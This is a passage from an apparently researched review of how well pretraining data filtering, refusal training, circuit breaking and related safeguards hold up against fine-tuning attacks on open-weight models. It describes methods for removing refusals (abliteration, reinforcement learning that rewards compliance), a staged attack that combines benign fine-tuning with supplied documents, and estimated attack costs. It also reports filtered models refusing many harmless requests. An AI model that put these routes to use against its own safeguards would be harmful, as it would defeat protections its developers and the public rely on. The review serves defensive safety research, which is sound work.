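Glarou and Jaggi's attacker only has to predict PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model, which was trained on web pages and had no special training on PubMed articles. Three steps of fine-tuning cover about 60 passages, which is far too little to teach much medicine but may be enough for a model to pick up the style and layout of a biomedical article. The team's results on medical questions support this explanation. Before the attack, the filtered 521-million-parameter model's loss on these questions was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's. When it had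 caught up on PubMed text, the difference was 1.54. It had become no better at answering medical questions, a task closer to what O'Brien and colleagues measured.

The subjects differ too. General medical prose overlaps with the biology and everyday health information that a filter leaves in the training data, while many WMDP-Bio questions ask for specific findings from specialised papers. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model was also trained on about 80 tokens per parameter instead of 20, which may make it harder to match.

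The effect of model size on the comparison is unclear. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, larger models needed slightly fewer tokens to undo filtering. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the opposite in models that learn to predict missing amino acids in protein sequences. They filtered viral proteins out of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the models on those proteins. Larger models learned faster but still needed more tokens to undo the filtering, because it had opened a wider gap between them and unfiltered models.

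Glarou and Jaggi also tuned their attacks more carefully than O'Brien and colleagues did. They chose the learning rate that worked fastest for each model and used the same optimiser as in pretraining, since a different one slows the attack. O'Brien and colleagues report a single learning rate, 0.00002, for their main attack. A better-tuned attack might have made faster progress against their models.

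Fully undoing the filter should take more than 305 million tokens, because O'Brien and colleagues present that figure as an amount that their models resisted. Maiwald and colleagues instead describe it as the amount needed to recover the lost performance.

Converting tokens to compute puts the studies on a common scale. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $n$ tokens takes about

$$C \approx 6Nn$$

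floating-point operations. The table uses this formula for the two language-model studies, and Maiwald and colleagues' own figures for their largest protein model. An exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ operations. Dollar costs follow Maiwald and colleagues' assumptions, which work out at roughly $3.30 per exaFLOP.

| Filtered model | Did the attack succeed? | Tokens | ExaFLOPs | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
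| Glarou and Jaggi, 1,030M, filtering alone | Yes, on PubMed loss | 0.10M | 0.0006 | $0.002 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1,030M, with suppression | Yes, on PubMed loss | 2.09M | 0.013 | $0.04 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9B | No, on benchmark accuracy | 305M | 12.6 | $42 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3B | Yes, on predicting viral proteins | About 0.8–1.3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the attack by O'Brien and colleagues would cost about $50, assuming the reported 17 hours on two processors covered all four runs. If a single run took 17 hours, it would cost about $170. Either way, computing costs alone would deter very few people.

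Suppression therefore raises the cost of the attack by a large ratio but a trivial amount of money, at least in a model of this size. It could matter more in a larger one. If suppression multiplied the resistance of the O'Brien models by 20, an attacker would need at least 6.1 billion tokens, costing roughly $800 to $1,000. The attacker could still afford that, but it equals 40 passes through the papers that O'Brien and colleagues used, and repeated passes usually teach a model less and less. The supply of good text might then limit the attacker before the price of computing does. No one has tested whether the ratio holds at that size or for a genuinely hazardous subject, and Glarou and Jaggi pretrained only one model for each setting.

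### Misinformation documents

Following a small-scale success at Anthropic, O'Brien and colleagues also hoped their false biology papers would make it harder to teach a filtered model the truth later. They tested two versions, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The "weak" version contained errors meant to escape a non-expert's notice. For the "strong" version, Claude altered the text drastically and filled it with references to high-school cell biology.

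The false papers slowed relearning slightly when the team tested the models with multiple-choice questions. They didn't help against the other attacks, and sometimes made the model more vulnerable. The team found no convincing evidence of a gain over filtering alone.

One explanation they offer is that Claude rewrote each paper separately, so the errors didn't add up to a consistent false picture that the model could come to believe. The training objective may also matter. Ordinary training on false papers still rewards a model for predicting the vocabulary and sentence patterns of biology, which an attacker would otherwise have to teach it. Glarou and Jaggi's suppression penalises the model for predicting such text. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that the training objective is the cause.

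### Gradient sealing

In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to stop a finished model from acquiring a capability it doesn't yet have. A filtered model poses the same problem. They argue that ordinary unlearning makes forbidden answers less likely but doesn't limit the gradients that later fine-tuning will produce.

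The method targets gates, small units inside each layer. A gate computes a number $u$ from the layer's input and passes it through the function $\phi(u) = u/(1+e^{-u})$. When an attacker fine-tunes the model, the change to a gate's weights is proportional to the slope of this function. The slope is 0.5 when $u$ is 0 but only about −0.0004 when $u$ is −10, so the weights of a gate with a very negative $u$ barely change.

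To find the gates that matter, the developer briefly fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on forbidden text and notes where $u$ rises most. The developer then discards the copy and trains the original model with an extra loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seal}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{ReLU}(u - \tau)^2\right],$$

which pushes the chosen gates below a negative threshold $\tau$ on forbidden text. Other terms suppress forbidden answers and preserve normal performance.

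Li and colleagues did not test the method on a model with filtered pretraining data. Their closest test used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They fine-tuned models on 180 of the authors, then had an attacker try to teach the models about the other 20. The models started without that knowledge, but a few hundred facts about imaginary people are much easier to learn than a scientific field.

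The results were mixed. In the more realistic version of the test, the attacker trains on different facts from those the developer used. After five passes through the data, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 12.4% with sealing and 16.3% without it on a measure of how much of the answers it could reproduce. Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model tested, scored 92.9% with sealing and 90.9% without any defence. Sealing cut the larger model's score to 45.1% only when the developer had used exactly the same facts as the attacker, which a real developer can't count on.

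They also tested sealing on hazardous biology with Zephyr-7B, an unfiltered model. After 125 fine-tuning steps, the sealed model scored 34.1% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 65.4% without a defence. RMU did nearly as well, at 34.8%, although stronger attacks undo it almost completely. This attack used a learning rate of 0.000004, a fifth of the rate O'Brien and colleagues used, and was probably too weak to show whether sealing lasts longer than RMU.

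### Weight locking

Weight locking is meant to slow every kind of fine-tuning. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a version that slows each training step, whatever the text. In one test on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning took 17 to 39 times as long as it did without the lock. The team regards resistance to harmful fine-tuning as a special case of this general slowdown. The tests used material such as WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and Alpaca, a set of instructions, so they don't show how well locking would hinder an attacker trying to teach a filtered model a hazardous subject.

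Filtering increases the number of tokens an attacker needs, and locking increases the time each token takes, so in principle their effects should multiply. This holds only if the attacker can't convert the locked model back into an ordinary one. Biological models would be a natural place to try the combination. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developers of the genome model Evo 2 and the protein model ESM3-open already leave many viral sequences out of their training data. Locking would also slow down every researcher who wants to adapt such a model for legitimate work.

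## How does filtering interact with refusal training?

Filtering seems to help or hinder refusal training depending on what the filter removes. Safety training sometimes worked less well on models pretrained without toxic or generally harmful text than on models that had seen it. Filtering out technical knowledge doesn't seem to have this drawback, and in one experiment it made refusals easier to teach. OpenAI's gpt-oss models combine filtering with refusal training, but the published tests can't show how much the filter contributes.

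### Filtering out harmful text in general

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 for harmful content such as harassment, fraud, malware and violence. Two classifiers rated each page, and the team used the higher score to miss as little harmful content as possible.

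The strictest version of the training data kept only pages with a score of 0. Other versions reused the harmful pages after a language model rewrote them. The model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 as educational text that explains the context. It turned pages with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then turned those dialogues into articles about ethics.

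Every model then had the same instruction tuning, with about 10% refusal examples, and all of them looked safe afterwards. The team then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests from standard benchmarks.

| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
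| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with ethics articles | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. That may be right, but the strictest filter also left a narrower corpus, and they warn elsewhere that training only on safe pages risks losing factual coverage. A five-point difference between two pretraining runs could also be partly chance. Adding material had a much larger effect, with a difference of nearly 24 points between the strictest filter and the full mixture.

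Timing mattered here, as it did for suppression. The team inserted a special marker into unsafe passages so that the model would learn to distinguish them from safe ones. Compliance after the mathematics fine-tuning was about 8% when they used the marker during pretraining and about 30% when they introduced it only in instruction tuning.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the effect of adding abusive text to pretraining data instead of filtering it out. They pretrained one-billion-parameter models on C4, a cleaned collection of web text, mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse. They kept the amount of clean text constant, varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained two models for each mixture.

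Their reason for expecting toxic data to help comes from how models store concepts. A model often represents a concept as a direction in its activations, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. For a concept $i$ with direction $v_i$ (a vector of length 1), they define its entanglement as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert,$$

the largest overlap with any other concept. Three directions spread evenly in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them crowd to within 10 degrees of each other, the third can stand almost at right angles to both, with an entanglement of about 0.09. The crowded pair then has an entanglement of 0.98, and changing one of the two concepts will disturb the other.

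In a tiny model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled. A language model trained on little toxic text might therefore represent toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, and a safeguard aimed at toxicity might then damage other abilities. The evidence for this in the one-billion-parameter models is modest. Simple classifiers applied to the activations detected toxic text more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan data, but by less than one percentage point on average.

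The differences after post-training were larger. The table below compares the clean model with the one that had 10% toxic data. Toxicity scores range from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and lower is better in every column. "Steering" shifts the model's activations away from toxicity while it generates text. "Preference training" is DPO, a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

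| Pretraining data | Safeguard | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic | Preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
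| 10% toxic | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The preference-training result matters most here, because developers often teach refusals with similar methods. The model with toxic data started out more toxic than the model without it but ended up clearly less toxic, with almost the same increase in general loss. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, its advantage was much smaller, at about two points. The strong steering results aren't a fair comparison, even though they show the largest gap, because steering damaged the model with toxic data more. When the increase in general loss was similar, that model did better on ToxiGen and slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts.

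Li and colleagues also attacked the models by adding optimised strings to the prompt, using 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the one trained with toxic data. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the other. This 7.5-point gap has a standard error of about five points, so it is weak evidence that filtering makes a model easier to attack.

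O'Brien and colleagues say both studies found that filtered models were sometimes less robust to attacks through the prompt after safety fine-tuning. This is slightly imprecise, because Maini and colleagues found the gap after benign fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues attacked steered models, not models with refusal training. The two studies better support the broader claim that removing examples of bad behaviour from pretraining can make it harder for post-training to control that behaviour.

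### A follow-up on the same models

To find out why their biology results looked so different, O'Brien and colleagues tested two instruction-tuned models from Maini and colleagues, one pretrained on unfiltered data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They kept unmodified copies of both models and made other versions using circuit breaking (CB), CB with latent adversarial training (CB+LAT), or training on harmful answers that Claude had rewritten to be plausible but wrong.

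The tests used five attacks: solved examples in the prompt, optimised strings, perturbations of the activations, and two kinds of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning ran for 1,218 steps on 3,900 harmful requests with answers. GPT-4o then graded responses to 250 other requests on whether the model tried to comply and how well it succeeded.

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered ones, but were substantially more vulnerable on average to examples in the prompt. Optimised strings and perturbed activations had fairly little effect on any of the models, even after the team tuned the attacks. Circuit breaking (CB) was effective both alone and combined with latent adversarial training (CB+LAT), but training on wrong answers was largely ineffective.

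In the biology models, filtering helped against both kinds of attack. In both experiments, circuit breaking resisted prompt examples better than filtering did. A developer who has filtered for general harmfulness therefore has at least as much reason to add circuit breaking as one who has filtered out biology. The team cautions that results from models with 1.7 billion parameters may not hold for much larger ones.

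### Knowledge and propensities

O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works against knowledge but not against propensities. They use "knowledge" to mean precise facts that a model can learn only from a small share of its training documents, such as the result of a virology experiment. A model can't work out such a result if it never read it. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as writing abuse or attempting to comply with a harmful request. It doesn't require precise information, so a model can develop it without the documents that show it most clearly. For example, a model that has read only polite text still knows most of the words in an insult.

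The hypothesis explains the studies' different results fairly well. Filtering out harmful text gave little lasting protection when models were tested on compliance and toxicity, while filtering out biology text gave a lot when models were tested on facts. O'Brien and colleagues also cite Lee and colleagues (2025), who suppressed capabilities by training small models on filtered data and reached similar conclusions about knowledge.

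But the comparison changes several things at once. The follow-up models have a quarter as many parameters as the biology models. They were also instruction-tuned, unlike the biology models, and a different team filtered their data with a different classifier. A cleaner test would apply each filter separately to the same corpus, train a model on each version, and measure factual knowledge and compliance in every model.

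The grading in the follow-up makes the result harder to interpret. GPT-4o's grade depended partly on how correct and specific an answer was, so a filter that removed technical knowledge should have lowered the score even when the model complied. The models may have been too small to learn enough technical knowledge for the filter to matter. Or the filter may not have removed technical sources such as chemistry textbooks, which are neither toxic nor obviously harmful.

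The hypothesis also explains why filtering fails to stop a bad propensity better than it explains why filtering might make one worse. To explain the worsening, O'Brien and colleagues keep the earlier idea that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it, but apply it only to propensities. They don't test this mechanism directly. Examples in the prompt might work better on a filtered model because it is worse at recognising them as harmful, or because the filter changed the corpus in some other way.

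Filtering can work even when knowledge isn't concentrated in a small share of documents, but the filter then needs to be more precise. Medical facts turn up all over the web, yet Rathi and Radford filtered them out effectively. With token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

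Many dangerous abilities are skills rather than isolated facts or propensities. A model that can find security flaws in software may have learned to do so from ordinary programming text, and removing all of that text would ruin the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences, but notes that research hasn't established which training content leads to which capabilities. The distinction between knowledge and propensities is therefore of little help with such skills, though it is a reasonable guide for biology and toxicity.

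Casper and colleagues expect pretraining data to shape a model's propensities as well as its knowledge. The results of Maini and colleagues support this, provided the developer adds suitable text rather than only filtering. A developer could remove documents that teach hazardous facts and add dialogues in which an assistant refuses to discuss those facts. The dialogues would need checking, because a language model that writes them from hazardous documents may include some of the facts.

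If filtering leaves hazardous biology entangled with other subjects, circuit breaking (CB) should damage general ability more in a filtered model than in an unfiltered one. MMLU scores for EleutherAI's biology models give mixed evidence for this. CB lowered scores more in the filtered models than in the unfiltered one, but CB+LAT lowered them less in the filtered models, and differences this small could be chance.

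### Refusing questions about a missing subject

A developer who filters out hazardous biology may still want the model to decline questions about it, but a model that doesn't know a subject may not be able to recognise it. Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine and found that the result depends on how the developer filters.

They compared document filtering with two ways of filtering individual tokens. Token removal replaces each medical token with a placeholder. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens as context but doesn't train the model to predict them.

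The researchers further trained 1.8-billion-parameter chat models on two sets of prompts. The models learned to refuse common medical questions from the public in one sentence, and to respond normally to everyday instructions from a dataset called Alpaca. The researchers chose Alpaca because its wording is similar to that of the medical questions, and they removed the medical questions it contained. They repeated the training with three random seeds, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether responses to new questions were refusals.

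| Filtering method | Refusals of medical questions | Refusals of other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more than for other questions | Nearly as many as for medical questions |

The results were similar when the models learned to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence. Refusal training worked better combined with token removal than it did alone, but with document filtering, the model didn't learn which requests to refuse and turned down many harmless ones.

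Rathi and Radford think that refusal training is quite easy for a token-filtered model because the model has to separate text of a kind it has trained on from text of a kind it hasn't. Toxicity is harder because a model filtered for it has still seen nearly all the words that occur in toxic text, only in other contexts, so it has to judge how they are being used. If this is right, these results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues.

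Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations could tell medical tokens from other tokens nearly as well in filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the small gap shrank as models grew. But the classifiers had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease in the filtered models. One would expect this if those models recognised medicine mostly by its unfamiliarity, because two unfamiliar subjects look much alike.

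The same idea may explain why document filtering did worse, though the team didn't test this. Document filtering leaves medical words in documents that are mainly about something else and removes a good deal of ordinary text along with the medical documents, so the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text is less sharp. The idea is also consistent with the loss masking result. Loss masking keeps medical words in the training text, so they are probably more familiar to the model than they would be after filtering, and the masked model refused no more often than the unfiltered one.

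If refusals follow the filter's boundary, a developer can't train the model to refuse only some questions within the filtered subject. A model trained without virology could probably learn to refuse virology questions, but it might not learn to refuse questions about enhancing a virus while answering those about vaccines. This matters less than it would in an unfiltered model, because the filtered model can't answer many vaccine questions well anyway. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models sometimes gave fluent but completely false answers to medical questions. A refusal is more useful to an honest user than a false answer, so refusal training can make a filtered model more reliable as well as safer.

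The experiment measured how well refusals carried over to new questions, not how well they withstood an attack. The refusal training also seems to have been fairly light, because if token removal doubled the refusal rate, the unfiltered model refused at most half of the medical questions. Refusals that depend on the model's unfamiliarity with a subject may weaken once someone fine-tunes the model on that subject.

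The result for document filtering is especially relevant because O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents. Their biology filter removed a much narrower subject than medicine, so refusal training on their models might cause less over-refusal. Other researchers could test this on the released models.

### What happened when OpenAI attacked gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are a rare case in which a developer combined filtering with refusal training in a capable open-weight release and then published a serious attempt to undo the safeguards. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. After pretraining, it taught the models to refuse through deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules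 before it answers.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. They ran the attack on gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, just before its release. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good data and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch.

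The researchers first removed the model's refusals with a further round of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate close to 0% without lowering its scores on general benchmarks. To improve its ability in biology, they then trained it on biology questions and on finding errors in laboratory protocols, and gave it practice with a web browser.

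They measured the outcome with four tests of their own and four from SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks:

- On a set of long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the attack, it did better than human experts.
- On finding errors in protocols, it remained below the experts even after training aimed at exactly this weakness.
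- Compared with o3, a closed OpenAI model, it was one point better on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and worse on OpenAI's other three tests. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average.
- Compared with other open-weight models, it was usually the best, but often by little. It beat DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing by about 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the attacked model didn't reach "High" biological capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues also judged that releasing the model would add little to what other open-weight models could already do. They didn't fine-tune those other models in the same way, so, as they say, they underestimated what the others could do in the worst case. They therefore probably overstated gpt-oss's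 lead.

The effect of refusal training is clearest on the written questions, where it accounted for the released model's score of zero. The attack removed all of that protection. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes one such attack, abliteration, which edits the weights to remove a direction in the activations associated with refusal. It takes minutes on consumer hardware, and edited versions of popular models usually appear online within days of release. Much of the model's capability remains accessible afterwards, which is a strong reason to combine refusal training with filtering.

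Russinovich suggests a different safeguard for this situation. He trains a model to behave normally until someone removes its refusals, and then to give fluent answers that contain a serious error. It met his criteria in seven of eight models, including gpt-oss-20b, where 51% to 90% of answers to new hazardous requests contained a flaw that would make them fail. An attacker could still recover some correct answers by sampling many times. He says the method can be combined with filtering, but the two may overlap because he built the false answers from correct ones that the model gave after an attack, and a well-filtered model would give fewer correct answers.

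### Why these tests can't isolate the filter

Wallace and colleagues had no version of gpt-oss trained identically but without the filter, so they couldn't attack both versions to measure what the filter added. Instead, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar scores on general benchmarks. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology because OpenAI hadn't halved its biology data. After both models had the same training against refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

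They conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They also see a possible benefit, which is that attackers may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology. Both conclusions follow if the amount of biology data made little difference in the range tested. But the test only halved some datasets, which is much milder than removing a subject. A training set of trillions of tokens can still contain a great deal of biology after half of several collections is removed. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove every document on the subject they targeted.

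The comparison may not measure the effect of the filters for hazardous content. Wallace and colleagues mention only the halved datasets as a difference between the models' data. OpenAI had built the filters for GPT-4o, an earlier model, and may have applied them to o4-mini as well. If so, both models had the filters and their effect would cancel out. The two models may also differ in size, architecture and other training data, any of which could hide a modest effect on biology.

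Filtering was also poorly suited to resisting this attack. The model could use a browser to look up what it had never learned, and the biology training, which included questions from the WMDP benchmark, taught it some of the missing knowledge. An attack like this is right for estimating the worst case, but it is a poor measure of how much knowledge a filter kept out. A better test of that would be to remove only the refusals and then question the model without giving it a browser.

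OpenAI could run a proper comparison on its smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, by pretraining it once more without the filter, then applying refusal training to one copy of each version and not to another. Comparing the four models would show the effect of each safeguard alone and of both together. Training gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer processor-hours than the 2.1 million used for gpt-oss-120b, but the extra pretraining run would still need at least 13 times as many as a run by O'Brien and colleagues.

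### Testing a 2026 release without its refusals

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss family of open models, describes a kind of test that requires fewer resources. Before release, the developers evaluate each candidate model alongside an abliterated version of it to confirm that dangerous capabilities are absent whether or not the model refuses. The tests cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, as well as disinformation and other misuse, in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. Outside groups also get early access, including Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

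Testing an abliterated version of the model is a sensible routine check for any developer who relies on filtering, because it measures what the model knows once its refusals are removed. It is a weaker test than the one OpenAI ran, because abliteration teaches the model nothing new, and a model that passes could still acquire the capability with some fine-tuning. The original and abliterated versions share the same pretraining, so the difference between their scores measures the effect of refusal training, not of data filtering.

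## Do combined safeguards fail together under strong fine-tuning?

Combined safeguards can fail together, but they don't always. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their biology models and then put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. No model resisted this attack, including those with both filtering and circuit breaking. However, fine-tuning on harmless text quickly disabled circuit breaking but left filtering's protection in place. More recent experiments suggest that filtering's resistance to fine-tuning also depends partly on how the released weights are scaled, so filtering may be easier to undo than it first appeared.

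### Independent and shared failures

The usual case for a second layer multiplies probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that filtering fails against 10% of attacks and a post-training safeguard fails against 20%. If the failures are independent, both layers fail against only 2% of attacks. If one cause defeats both, so that every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the safeguard, both fail against 10%, and the safeguard adds nothing. In general,

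$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(F)\,P(S \mid F),$$

where $F$ means that filtering fails and $S$ that the safeguard fails. The last factor is how often the safeguard fails against attacks that have already beaten the filter. It is 20% in the independent case and 100% in the other.

Even a rare shared cause of failure can make both layers much more likely to fail together. Suppose that 5% of attackers can fine-tune the model well enough to defeat both layers, and that failures are independent among the rest. To keep the overall failure rates at 10% for filtering and 20% for the safeguard, filtering has to fail against 5.3% of the remaining attackers and the safeguard against 15.8%. Both layers then fail against about 5.8% of all attackers, nearly three times the 2% expected if all failures were independent.

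*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI safety techniques. Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. They analyze circuit breaking, as one way of intervening on a model's internal representations, but not pretraining data filtering.

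By this argument, circuit breaking can be worth adding to a filtered model even if it is the weaker layer, as long as it fails against different attacks than filtering does. But percentages like these describe accidents better than attacks, because a machine part fails more or less at random, whereas an attacker can try several methods and keep whichever works. Engineers also try to keep backup components from depending on the same power supply or control system. In an open-weight model, both safeguards are in the same weights, so anyone who can change the weights can tamper with both.

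### The cost of defeating two layers

Because enough fine-tuning can undo any known safeguard, the amount of fine-tuning an attack needs is often a more useful measure than its probability of success. Let $C_F$ be the number of fine-tuning tokens needed to teach a filtered model the missing subject, and let $C_S$ be the number needed to remove the post-training safeguard. If these tasks require separate training, the attacker needs $C_F + C_S$ tokens, but if the same run does both, the attacker needs only the larger of the two. For example, if $C_F$ were 100 million and $C_S$ were 60 million (invented figures), the attack would take 160 million tokens in the first case and 100 million in the second.

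A single fine-tuning run can plausibly undo both filtering and circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on hazardous papers teaches the model the filtered subject, and it probably also reverses circuit breaking because it trains the model to predict the kind of text that circuit breaking disrupts. Undoing refusal training may require separate training. In its attack on gpt-oss, for instance, OpenAI used one round of training to remove refusals and another to improve the model's biology capabilities.

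When one safeguard takes much less fine-tuning to undo than the other, the total hardly depends on whether an attacker has to undo them separately or can undo both at once. O'Brien and colleagues used about 30,500 tokens per fine-tuning step. If removing circuit breaking takes 500 steps, in line with the several hundred they give for existing safeguards, it requires about 15 million tokens. Their filtered models were still behind the unfiltered one after 305 million. Undoing both safeguards therefore takes at least 320 million tokens if the two jobs are separate and at least 305 million if they aren't. This 5% difference would be hard to see in a plot of benchmark scores, and it is consistent with the team's cautious description of the gain from combining the safeguards.

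Glarou and Jaggi's RMU results can't show which rule holds because their main comparison didn't include a model with RMU but no filtering. Without that model, the separate effects of RMU and filtering can't be added and compared with their combined effect.

### The staged attack

In the attacks described so far, the attacker had to teach the model the subject that filtering had removed. In the staged attack by O'Brien and colleagues, the prompt supplies the information instead. They first fine-tuned the models and then gave them the open-book test, which includes an abstract in the prompt. After fine-tuning, circuit breaking no longer kept the filtered models from using the abstract.

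The combination fails because filtering relies on circuit breaking to stop the model from using documents an attacker supplies. Once fine-tuning has removed circuit breaking, the attacker has an ordinary filtered model and can provide the filtered information in a document.

An attacker can therefore choose between two routes. One is to fine-tune until the model has learned the subject. The other is to fine-tune only until circuit breaking stops working, then find suitable documents. If $C_D$ is the cost of finding the documents, the combined defence costs the attacker

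$$C = \min\{\max(C_F,\, C_S),\; C_S + C_D\},$$

assuming that a single run can undo both layers. Under the estimates above, the staged route needs about 15 million tokens of fine-tuning, a twentieth of what the filtered models withstood. A better filter would raise $C_F$ but do nothing to make the staged route harder. For that, the developer needs a safeguard that both blocks the use of hazardous documents and survives fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, describe this as an unaddressed problem.

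The estimate of 15 million tokens is rough because it is based on how long similar safeguards have lasted in other tests. Researchers could measure the real figure by fine-tuning a model with both layers and repeating the open-book test after 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. If the model's accuracy recovered within a few dozen steps, an attacker could easily undo circuit breaking. If recovery took thousands of steps, the staged attack would still work but would require more fine-tuning.

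The open-book test left out the difficulty of finding documents, which could also be considerable. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than non-experts at searching the web for answers in their field, and suggest the same may be true of language models. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. If they are right, removing a filtered model's circuit breaking would still leave an attacker with a worse research assistant than an unfiltered model.

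Filtering also limits what the attacker gains from the staged route, even though the two layers fail together on the open-book test. A short fine-tuning run may be enough to remove circuit breaking, but it won't teach a filtered model much virology, so the model will still do badly on questions that no supplied document answers. If the attacker does the same to an unfiltered model protected only by circuit breaking, the model can again use everything it learned about virology in pretraining.

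### Benign fine-tuning

Removing circuit breaking may not require hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning attack with the same settings but replaced the biology papers with Wikipedia articles from WikiText. The unfiltered models that used circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training, quickly regained their ability to answer the biology questions. The filtered models' scores didn't improve.

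One would expect this difference if fairly arbitrary changes to the weights are enough to uncover knowledge that circuit breaking has hidden. The filtered models had little such knowledge to uncover, and Wikipedia articles apparently taught them little of what the benchmark measures.

Benign fine-tuning is also the clearest evidence that the two safeguards fail under different attacks. It defeats circuit breaking but not filtering, and circuit breaking still works against a document in the prompt, which defeats filtering. Only an attack that combines the two methods, or that teaches the model the subject directly, defeats the combined safeguards.

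Many organisations fine-tune a model and connect it to a search tool for ordinary reasons. A hospital might fine-tune an open model on its own records, then add search so that staff can ask about recent papers. If the model had both safeguards, the fine-tuning would probably leave only the filtering. The search tool could then supply hazardous documents to anyone who asked, and the hospital would have carried out the staged attack by accident. The WikiText result makes the loss of the post-training safeguard likely but doesn't prove it, since it concerns circuit breaking in unfiltered models.

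A deliberate attacker who uses benign fine-tuning does not need to find hazardous training data, which is why O'Brien and colleagues call it an exceptionally low-cost attack. They argue that good data may be a greater obstacle than computing power, but this applies to teaching a filtered model the subject. Finding data is a much smaller obstacle in the staged route, where the attacker can fine-tune on Wikipedia and needs only the few documents relevant to a particular question.

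### Does missing information make relearning slow?

Everything so far assumes that filtering itself is hard to undo. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenge the usual explanation, that restoring information that isn't in the model must take an attacker a lot of training.

Information here means mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent. For example, if a developer excludes a randomly drawn set of harmful documents from training, the weights can't depend on which documents were drawn, so the mutual information between the weights and that set is zero. The question is whether a value of zero can certify tamper resistance by guaranteeing some minimum number of fine-tuning updates before an attack succeeds.

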